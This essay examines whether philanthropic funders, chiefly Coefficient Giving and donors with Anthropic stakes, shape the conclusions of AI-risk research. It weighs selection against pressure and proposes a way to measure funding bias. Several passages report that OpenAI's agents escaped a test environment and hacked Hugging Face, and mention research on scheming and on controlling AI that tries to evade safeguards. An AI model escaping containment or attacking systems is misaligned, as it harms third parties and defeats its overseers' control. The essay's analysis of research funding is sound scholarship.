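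The Gates Foundation rejected Kochi's argument, Fierce Biotech reported in *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*, and the WHO said he was not speaking for the organisation as a whole. Kochi wasn't a neutral observer, because he feared the foundation would take over the WHO's role in setting policy. Researchers could test his claim by checking peer-review records to see whether linked grantees scored each other's proposals more generously than outsiders did.

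Some grantees later defended the foundation against a different critical analysis. In a letter to *The Lancet*, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, recipients of the foundation's large malaria awards said the analysis had ignored organisations that received money through the main grantees. Their funding gave them a reason to write, but they also knew first-hand where the money went, and readers can check their objection.

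The case for selection is clearer, because the Gates Foundation openly chose which questions to pursue. According to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting* research, after the foundation called for the eradication of malaria in 2007, it emphasised a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease but wouldn't protect the vaccinated person. Such priorities can crowd out other questions even when the funder has no product to sell.

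### Telling selection from pressure

One way to tell the two apart is to compare researchers' views before and after a grant, as Holman and Bruner did for Morganroth.

But steady views like his don't rule out pressure, because a funder could also discourage researchers from changing their minds when new evidence appears. Winkle lost his contracts because he investigated side effects, and a more cautious researcher might have avoided the subject. Any comparison of funded researchers with similar ones who had no grant should therefore check whether both groups responded equally quickly to new evidence.

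The timing of publications could help reveal self-censorship. If grantees worry about renewal, they should publish fewer unwelcome results shortly before they reapply than at the start of a long grant. An anonymous survey could also ask grantees for their private estimates and compare these with the published ones. If the published estimates consistently favoured the funder more than the private ones, that would suggest pressure. Selection alone wouldn't create this difference, because the selected researchers believe what they publish.

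A guarantee of freedom to publish can stop a funder from suppressing a report, but it does little when a grantee decides not to write one, and it doesn't affect which grantees the funder chooses. Holman and Bruner discuss 2014 guidance for researchers who accept industry money, which recommends freedom to publish, protection for whistle-blowers, independent oversight and a variety of funders. They conclude that selection would still bias the field if researchers followed all of it perfectly. In the dam example, the foundation's choice of grantees would raise the average from 11% to 15.5% even if all 20 engineers were free to publish whatever they found.

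## Who pays for research on AI risk, and what else do they have at stake?

The more of a field a foundation pays for, the more it can shift that field by choosing its grantees. AI risk researchers study whether advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone design a new pathogen or by escaping human control, and how to prevent it. One funder pays for a large part of this work. Several of the main donors hold or have held shares in the companies that build these systems.

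### Where the money comes from

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly directs the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple also co-founded Coefficient. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. Roughly four-fifths of the total therefore came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

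According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and drawing them into the field). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which allocated about $34 million in 2025, including some $29 million to AI. His priorities for the fund include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, ran a $10 million programme for academic research on AI safety, but spends more on using and advancing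 AI. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, makes grants from a $665 million cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, which is hard to include in yearly totals because it was a one-off.

Grant-makers outnumber independent donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn are both backing Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, and Coefficient supports at least one organisation that makes its own grants.

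Governments and AI companies pay for research too. The United States, Britain and other countries have set up AI safety institutes, but philanthropy has funded some of the tests they use. Coefficient funded Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests that national institutes have adopted. A reviewer who used government evaluations as a neutral comparison group would therefore include some tests that the largest cause funder had paid for.

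The companies' spending is harder to count, because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is both safety research and product development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has committed $200 million to studying the effects of AI (Associated Press, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund*, 2026). The example given is AI's effect on the labour market, so it isn't clear how much of the money, if any, pays for research on catastrophic risks.

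### How large is the largest funder's share?

Estimates of Coefficient's share range from 22% to about 70%, depending mainly on what the total includes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calls the organisation's share "concentrated" without giving a percentage. But it puts philanthropy on climate risk at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies a total for AI of $450–750 million, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22–37%.

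Adding up individual funders' grants gives a much higher figure. Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and four smaller specialist funders gave roughly $154 million in 2025. Coefficient's $351 million was therefore about 70% of the combined total.

The share falls if the total includes work on other harms from AI. Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, launched Humanity AI in October 2025, with $500 million to spend over five years. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) lists Humanity AI's priorities as democracy, education, humanities, labour and security. The table includes it at $100 million a year, although its joint grant-making only began in late 2025. The last row adds a hypothetical $500 million for governments and companies, to show how much their spending could affect the share.

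| What the total includes | Coefficient | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety philanthropy in 2024, from Coefficient's comparison with climate | $168 million | $450–750 million | 22–37% |
| Specialist AI safety funders in 2025 | $351 million | $505 million | 70% |
| The same, plus Humanity AI | $351 million | $605 million | 58% |
| The same, plus $500 million from governments and companies (invented) | $351 million | $1,105 million | 32% |

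All these figures are rough. Some grants pass through two funders, so the totals may count them twice. Coefficient's figures may also leave out some of its policy work. Its published AI grants for 2025 add up to about $400 million, which would raise the last three shares by about three percentage points. The first two rows differ partly because they cover different years and Coefficient doubled its spending. Coefficient's estimate of the 2024 total probably also includes donors that the tally for 2025 misses.

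The total should include governments and companies when the question is who produces the evidence on AI risk. But a researcher at a university or a small non-profit can't draw on a company's payroll, so the 58% and 70% figures are a better guide to how much power Coefficient has over independent researchers.

Coefficient's share of specialist funding may fall in 2026 even as its spending triples. Rough forecasts put the other specialist funders' spending at about $780 million, including $350 million through Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. If Coefficient commits $1 billion, its share will be about 56%.

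### Technical, policy and forecasting work

A single percentage also hides large differences between kinds of research. Coefficient's technical team made a little over $140 million in grants in 2025, so less than half of Coefficient's $351 million seems to have gone to technical research. For 2024, Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles such records, reports $28 million of technical grants in the public database, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. These test what AI models can do, including dangerous things.

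The technical grants have since become far larger. In 2026 Coefficient approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Coefficient's grant-makers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep an AI system under control even if it tries to get round its safeguards.

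Forecasting gets less money, but it bears more directly on the funder's own beliefs. Epoch AI publishes data on how fast AI is improving, and Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million for it over three years, more than double the previous four years of support. Coefficient says it is spending faster partly because "transformative AI may arrive soon", so it is paying for measurements that could strengthen or weaken the case for its own strategy. A finding of slow progress would weaken the argument for haste, though Coefficient says most of the work would be worth doing anyway.

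Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records a two-year, $11.5 million grant to a think tank that works on AI standards and international governance. A donor's identity can affect how policy work is received. Coefficient says that right-of-centre groups benefit from having recognisably right-of-centre funders, and that some conservative groups may not be a good fit for Good Ventures.

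### Donors who own part of an AI company

Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund differ from plain cause funders because their donors have money in AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. According to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, Tallinn saw the investment as a way to support a company that put safety first and didn't expect much profit.

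Outsiders don't know exactly how much of Anthropic Jaan Tallinn owns. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), from an Estonian business newspaper, puts the company's value in the round he invested in at $623 million, while NDTV Profit gives about $461 million. Tallinn told the Estonian paper that later rounds had heavily diluted the stake held by his investment firm, Metaplanet. Still, Anthropic's shares began trading in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so each 1% of the company was worth $15 billion, more than 400 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away in 2025.

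Tallinn has said that his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that he is open to improving it. Disclosing this lets readers know what he does with the profits, but it doesn't separate his investments from his grant-making.

Moskovitz and Tuna have gone further. A spokesperson said the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That deals with private gain, but the spokesperson didn't name the non-profit, so outsiders can't check whether it still holds the shares or whether it funds AI research. If it does both, its AI research budget depends on Anthropic's share price.

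Such an arrangement can be fragile. An earlier donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, backed work on AI risk, and FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic. FTX collapsed in 2022, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that grantees of FTX's Future Fund faced clawbacks. Fortune (2025) reports that the Anthropic stake sold for $884 million in 2024 to help repay FTX's customers.

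It is hard to say which findings would benefit an Anthropic shareholder. Alarming research could lead to laws that cost the company money, or it could attract customers to a company with a reputation for caution. The limits on AI that Tallinn favours would presumably apply to Anthropic too, so advancing his cause may reduce the value of his investment. A coder who assumed that every shareholder wanted reassuring findings about AI could easily misclassify his interests.

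The incentive is clearer in research on one company's models, because bad news about OpenAI could help its rival Anthropic. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026. Redwood depends heavily on funding from Coefficient, whose main donors had invested in Anthropic. But OpenAI itself chose Redwood, and the funding tie is not evidence that the analysis was unfair.

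### Family, jobs and the conflict policy

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and by early 2025 he was working for Anthropic. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a little-known non-profit laboratory.

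Karnofsky has written that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic and also has equity in OpenAI, though he declined to give the amount. He added that he wasn't claiming this conflict of interest had no effect on his views. Before joining Anthropic, he wrote that it might prevent him from working on safety standards for AI companies at all.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now requires anyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of relevant financial interests and relationships, including those involving family, partners, close friends and former employers, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team can require the person to disclose any conflict to those who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or withdraw from the decision. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and Coefficient discourages them from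 joining grantees' boards.

These rules would cover a grant-maker whose spouse worked at Anthropic. The published summary doesn't mention the donors' own holdings. It defines a conflict as one between a person's private interests and official duties at Coefficient, which fits employees much better than the couple whose money they give away. It also doesn't count a belief about AI risk as a conflict, which is consistent with the narrow view that Bero and Grundy defend.

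### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI shares

Much larger sums may soon come from people at the AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the initial share price. The company is also putting 5% of its shares, about $75 billion, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which will be part of Anthropic. About half of the employees take part in a company scheme that matches their gifts of shares.

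Most of this money isn't available yet, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much of it will go to research on AI risk, and charities working on global poverty and animal welfare also hope for donations.

Coefficient is likely to handle some of the new giving. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels. Berger told him that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that Coefficient doesn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That is a fair description of Coefficient today, but it will become harder to maintain if Anthropic's founders and staff come to supply much of the budget.

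Smith's other main channel, the OpenAI Foundation, has a more direct stake. It is a non-profit that owns about 26% of OpenAI, a share worth around $220 billion in spring 2026. It plans to give away $1 billion across all causes in 2026, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its work on "AI resilience", which includes the safety of AI models. If the foundation paid for a study that damaged confidence in OpenAI's products, the study could reduce the value of the foundation's endowment. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World was also a hybrid funder, but it depended on Philip Morris International for cash, while the OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI.

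The technology news site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. This could distort research even if no donor pressures a grantee, because donors have more to spend on studying AI's dangers when AI shares rise and less if the shares crash, regardless of whether the dangers have changed.

### Money on the other side

Companies that sell AI have an obvious reason to pay for work that finds the risks exaggerated or regulation harmful, and free-market foundations may oppose regulation on principle. ABC News' *Foundations seek to advance AI for good* reported that in 2023 donors with technology fortunes were more likely to support projects that stress AI's benefits. The Schmidts, for example, had committed $125 million to advancing AI research and $148 million to helping young scientists use it. Such grants don't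 pay anyone to dispute the risks, but they add to the number of researchers with a stake in AI's success. Money for openly sceptical work can be harder to trace than Coefficient's, because US foundations list their grants on tax returns, while a company can pay a consultant or trade association without publishing a comparable record.

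## Has philanthropic money tilted conclusions about AI risk?

Nobody seems to have measured a funding effect in research on AI risk. The closest work is *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025), which covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It identifies funders from the papers' acknowledgements, a method that would also work for foundations. But it measures citations rather than conclusions, and it mainly compares large technology companies with public funders.

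All the other evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns who gets money and jobs, not what they find.

### A community that trains its own researchers

Most critics focus on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its early causes included malaria nets, and many members now rank an AI catastrophe among the most urgent problems. The movement's patrons include Moskovitz and Tallinn, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026).

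Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make the main academic critique in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, arguing that the AI safety community's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They examined web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. As an illustration, they imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job at an AI company and keeps reading safety papers posted on the same forums. They also say that grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund strengthened the community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI.

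This claim is mostly about selection, although the students partly select themselves. Some students also start to worry about AI because their friends do, without a funder selecting or pressuring them.

Ahmed and colleagues didn't compare funded researchers with unfunded ones. They also chose not to examine in depth the rival "AI ethics" community, which emphasises harms that AI already causes. Shared reading lists, friendships and jobs found through contacts might be just as common in that community, or in most academic fields. Their account explains how a belief could spread among researchers, but it doesn't show that the belief is exaggerated.

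Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a passage, from the same journal issue as their paper, claiming that the wealth and ideology of a "small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what researchers can say in computer science papers. This is closer to a charge against commercial sponsors than against foundations.

Some criticism comes from Transformer, a publication whose primary funder is Coefficient. Its article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* warns that funders and researchers live and work so close together that they may mistake groupthink for truth. It reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what the internal parts of an AI model do) "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. If he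 is right, funders have tilted the field by choosing topics and the people who work on them.

Transformer also quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. The paper warns that researchers who already fear rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and that a small, overlapping group writes most of the work. This concern is about researcher allegiance, which can bias results regardless of who funds the research.

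The article's clearest first-hand account of pressure concerns a company, OpenAI. A former employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects researchers were willing to start. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Such pressure would make published research look too reassuring, which is the opposite of the bias that critics of the foundations allege.

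### Fellows in Congress and grants to think tanks

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped to create. Grants for the 2022 group, who worked on AI or biosecurity, totalled $2,869,940, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*.

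Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on threats to human survival would steer lawmakers away from biased systems, misinformation and lost privacy. Her complaint is about lawmakers' attention, not about selection or pressure in research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, objected that the movement reaches students early, when they are forming lasting views. His objection is closer to selection, because it concerns who becomes an expert.

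There is some documentary evidence of selection. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that it doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Even if that is true, an advertisement that mentions catastrophic risks will still attract people who worry about them.

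Open Philanthropy also gave the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend it at his discretion. Matheny was already prominent in effective altruism and had been the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding at the time, according to the Washington Examiner article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

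RAND told Politico that strict rules keep funders from influencing its analysis, and CSET said that it had full control of its research and recommendations. Both were denying that funders had pressured them, but the grants look more like a funder choosing people who agreed with it, because Matheny already shared the funder's concerns. CSET's staff had a motive to censor themselves because the center depended on one donor, though Politico did not describe any case of someone changing or withholding a finding. CSET also pointed out that some of its researchers stressed present-day harms.

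Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the congressional fellowships a conflict of interest because the funder had ties to AI companies. But the fellows help write laws rather than produce research findings, so even a serious conflict there wouldn't show whether papers on AI risk are biased.

Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into causal steps and finds some of them weak. One step is the claim that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster development then made more people worry.

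### Accusations by officials and industry

In 2025 an unnamed former Defense Department official accused Matheny of deliberately placing people who shared his "AI-doomerism worldview" in government and contractor roles. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, which reported the accusation, also quotes a 2017 speech in which Matheny encouraged effective altruists to take government jobs and said that even fairly junior positions could carry great influence. RAND replied that Matheny believes a wide range of views is essential. The speech supports the claim that he selected people for their views, but it is about government jobs, not research results.

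The accusations multiplied in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Donald Trump called such warnings a hoax and said the people behind them would turn out to be working for others who didn't have America's interests at heart, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). If this is a claim about research at all, it is that researchers were pressured into their conclusions, and he offered no evidence for it.

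According to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, says that groups tied to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a premeditated campaign that used the Hugging Face break-in to win support for a slowdown. Both accusations concern advocacy rather than selection or pressure, and advocates can coordinate a campaign around a sound finding as easily as a false one.

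The accusers have interests too, though that doesn't make their accusations false. The Straits Times reports in *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue* that technology companies and their executives gave more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link an industry-backed political committee to anonymous accounts that mock people who worry about AI.

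Some people who want philanthropists to fund more of this work make a more careful version of the charge. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a body, funded mainly by foundations, that would search public sources for signs of AI systems escaping control. It concedes that AI safety philanthropy is "not ideologically neutral". Donors' assumptions about what the risk is and when it will arrive could affect what the body monitors and how it describes the results. The paper also warns that donors can withdraw quickly, which could create silent pressure.

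### The defenders' case

Many of the people involved held their views before the money arrived. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, according to AFP's *Effective Altruism*. Open Philanthropy dates its spending on scientific research from 2014, so the idea predates that funding.

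That doesn't rule out a selection effect, because we can't infer from Yudkowsky's beliefs in 2005 how many people who share them would have research jobs in 2026 without Coefficient's grants.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that participants changed their positions only modestly, if at all, after reading about AI safety, and that very different readings produced similar responses. If opinions are this hard to shift, a funder will have more influence by choosing whom to fund than by changing experts' minds. But reading an article is a much weaker influence than working for five years in an organisation where everyone agrees.

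Defenders also point to worried people who don't depend on the foundations. After the Hugging Face break-in, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, complained that the government was doing too little. That July, 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the development of automated AI research. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, argues that companies discourage their staff from discussing these fears and that some people resign so they can speak. That would be odd if the companies were spreading the fears to sell their products.

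The separation from philanthropic money isn't complete, though. According to the Stanford Review, the employees' letter had organisational help from Encode AI, whose backers include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that Bannon signed a letter from a group called Humans First. Staff of the Center for AI Safety founded that group, and The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the movement, says the center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient. The grants may have helped people organise and publicise their concern, but that doesn't show that the grants created it.

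The strongest part of the defence is a break-in that OpenAI disclosed despite the embarrassment, in which its agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company. Believing this account doesn't require trusting a foundation. An Economist editorial, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, says that many recent incidents resemble scenarios that effective altruists described on blogs years ago. It also credits them with repeatedly predicting how fast AI would improve.

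Those predictions deserve some credit, but a fair assessment would also count the scenarios that didn't happen. We also can't infer from the incident how likely AI is to cause a much larger disaster. METR and Redwood Research, which both belong to the community that critics distrust, published a long analysis of the incident. A reader could accept OpenAI's basic account and still question that community's interpretation.

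Congressman Ted Lieu's change of position shows how an event can persuade where advocacy alone did not. Lieu had once said that advanced AI left him "freaked out", but a year later he told Politico (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*) that fear wasn't a sufficient basis for legislation and that he wanted to know what harm Congress would be preventing. By then IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the billionaire Charles Koch were all backing efforts against strict rules. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and cited the break-in. He has also accepted donations from Anthropic, so the break-in may not have been the only influence on him.

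### Funded work that pointed the other way

If funders tilt this field towards concluding that AI is dangerous and will advance quickly, their grantees' work should rarely suggest that AI is less capable than people think or that it will develop slowly. Three recent studies suggested this, although the funding link is clear for only one.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, which was awkward for anyone who expected AI to speed up its own development soon. In a follow-up the next year, the results leaned towards a speed-up, but METR considered them unreliable, partly because developers had become reluctant to do tasks without AI. Transformer notes that METR has hired people from Coefficient and other organisations in the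 movement, but these personnel ties don't establish who paid for the trial.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gets most of its money from Coefficient, according to the Stanford Review. Coefficient thinks transformative AI may arrive soon. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a very different view from a panel of experts, whose median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which moves its own position closer to Coefficient's.

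In February 2026 researchers published a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with little training do laboratory biology. They found no significant difference on the main outcome, though they used models from mid-2025 and newer ones might do better. A coder should check who paid for the trial before counting it as a counter-example, because AI companies would welcome a finding that their models don't help novices make pathogens.

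These studies are better evidence against pressure than against selection. METR published its trial, which a grantee afraid of losing funding might have delayed or withheld. But we can't see any results that other grantees chose not to publish.

A funder can also strongly favor certain views when choosing grantees and still fund a few unwelcome findings. Suppose researchers chosen without regard to their views would produce 40 reassuring papers in every 100, and a funder's choice of grantees cuts this to 20. The literature would be badly tilted, but a defender of the funder could still name 20 reassuring papers. To detect the tilt, someone has to count all the papers, including those nobody cites in an argument.

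The institute's panel is slightly more informative about selection than the other two studies, because the easiest way to get an early date for AGI was to choose experts who expected one. Evidently the institute didn't choose only such experts. But we can't infer from one panel how Coefficient's other grantees choose their participants, questions or methods.

It is also unclear how disappointed the funder would have been. Slow progress would leave more time to make AI safe, which people who fear a catastrophe should welcome, and would weaken the case for spending money quickly. A coder could reasonably class Coefficient as having no preference about the METR result, in which case the result isn't a counter-example.

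### How to measure it

A reviewer could begin with public grant records. In April 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy awarded $14,459,002 to alignment projects after an open call, and its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* names many of the recipients and their universities. The reviewer would collect every relevant paper these people wrote in the three years before and the three years after the grant. Records from other years and funders would enlarge the sample.

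Many papers would then drop out. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that safety research has a wide range of aims, many of them unrelated to existential risk. A paper that makes an image classifier more reliable, for example, may have no conclusion about catastrophe to code. The reviewer should keep only papers that answer a question that concern about catastrophe depends on, such as how fast AI is improving, whether models deceive users or help people make weapons, or whether a particular safeguard works.

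For each question, a reviewer needs to state which result the funder hoped for, based on documents written before the papers. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* says that AI systems could pursue goals nobody gave them, and that research can help "clarify and mitigate" the likelihood of this. A finding that models deceive their users would therefore support the funder's stated concern. A finding that a safeguard works would also suit the funder, because it would help mitigate the risk, and the reviewer should probably record no preference on that question.

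Coders who don't know who wrote or funded a paper would grade it as alarming, reassuring or mixed. They should grade the results and the abstract separately, since authors can report a modest result accurately and then describe it dramatically in the abstract. Using coders who disagree about AI risk would help, as would publishing how often they graded the same paper differently.

The study needs a mixed category for papers with both philanthropic and government funding. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), for example, acknowledges funding from both the Long Term Future Fund, which belongs to the effective altruism movement, and DARPA, the US military's research agency.

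The hardest decision is the comparison group:

| Possible comparison | Problem |
|---|---|
| Safety papers by AI companies | The companies sell the systems they study |
| AI ethics researchers | Many are committed to the view that present harms matter more |
| Government evaluations | Some use tests that Coefficient paid for |
| Publicly funded or unfunded academics | Few may have studied the same question |
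| Unsuccessful applicants to the same call | Coefficient would have to release their names |

The ethics group is also a poor baseline because a gap between the two fields could just reflect their different subjects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes them as sharing vocabulary but differing in motivation and scope. The best available baseline is probably academics with public funding or no funding, matched to the grantees by question, year and type of AI model. The year matters a great deal because tests of a 2023 model and a 2026 model could produce opposite results and both be correct. Company papers should form a separate group.

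The sample would have to be fairly large. If 60% of the philanthropically funded papers reached alarming conclusions, compared with 45% of the others, the odds ratio would be about 1.8. With 40 papers in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.75 to 4.5, so the difference could be due to chance. With 200 in each, it would run from about 1.2 to 2.7. Papers by the same team aren't independent, so the reviewer would need more than 200.

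The same records would help distinguish selection from pressure. If the grantees' papers were already unusually alarming before 2022 and stayed that way, the funder probably chose the grantees for their views. If the papers became more alarming than those of comparable researchers after the grant, the cause could be pressure, but it could also be new friends, new colleagues or a bigger computing budget.

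## Does a philanthropist's need for accurate estimates hold bias in check?

Until someone measures the bias directly, defenders of philanthropic research can argue that funders have an interest in accuracy. A company profits when other people believe something false about its product, even if its own managers know the truth. But a donor who wants results is worse off when it believes something false itself. A foundation that wrongly thinks a malaria drug works will buy the drug without preventing any deaths, so it should be willing to pay for accurate estimates.

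Even a donor that exaggerates in public needs an accurate private estimate to decide where its money should go, so this argument doesn't assume that donors are unusually honest. A donor that overestimates one problem has less money for others. If Coefficient Giving is wrong about AI, it could waste much of the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026.

The argument is a good reason to expect foundations to test their remedies, but a weaker reason to expect them to check how large a problem is, because a foundation can be badly wrong about its size and still make the same grants.

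### A study that changes no grant

Suppose a donor will fund work against some catastrophe if the risk exceeds 1%, and believes the risk is 10%. A study that lowered the estimate to 5% would not change any grants, so it would be worth little to the donor. It could still matter a great deal to a government, an insurer or anyone else who relies on the number.

Suppose a donor's programme costs $100 million and does $100 million of good for each percentage point of risk, so it breaks even at a risk of 1%. A government is considering a law that costs $8 billion and does $1 billion of good per percentage point, so it breaks even at 8%. Both initially estimate the risk at 10%, so the donor plans to fund the programme and the government plans to pass the law. The table shows what two studies would be worth to each of them.

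| Possible results of the study | Worth to the donor | Worth to the government |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 15%, equally likely | Nothing | $1.5 billion |
| 0.1% (one chance in ten) or 11.1% | $9 million | $790 million |

The donor would fund the programme whether the result was 5% or 15%. The government would drop the law if the result was 5%, avoiding a net loss of $3 billion, and a 50% chance of avoiding that loss is worth $1.5 billion. A result of 0.1% would save the donor $90 million but has only a one in ten chance of occurring.

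The example understates the donor's need for accurate estimates because it makes the grant all or nothing. A donor that divides a fixed budget among several causes might move money when an estimate halves, so it would have more reason to pay for precision.

### Private guidance and public persuasion

A donor may also want research to persuade other people. Suppose the donor in the example thinks the law is worth passing even at 5%, but the government disagrees. Publishing an estimate of 5% would then defeat the law without changing the donor's own view of whether to support it. The donor gains in this case when others believe the higher number, much as a company would. Bloomberg Philanthropies was in a similar position when it responded to criticism of its e-cigarette campaign by stressing the rise in vaping by children.

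The John Templeton Foundation, which funds work on science and religion, gave early support to an institute that promoted the health benefits of religion (Silk, 2006, *Hold the Prayers*). A $20,000 grant for getting articles into popular magazines was to be paid at $2,000 per article placed. This rewarded publicity whether or not the articles were accurate. But the foundation later spent $2.4 million on a trial that could have embarrassed it.

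### Fifty quiet years

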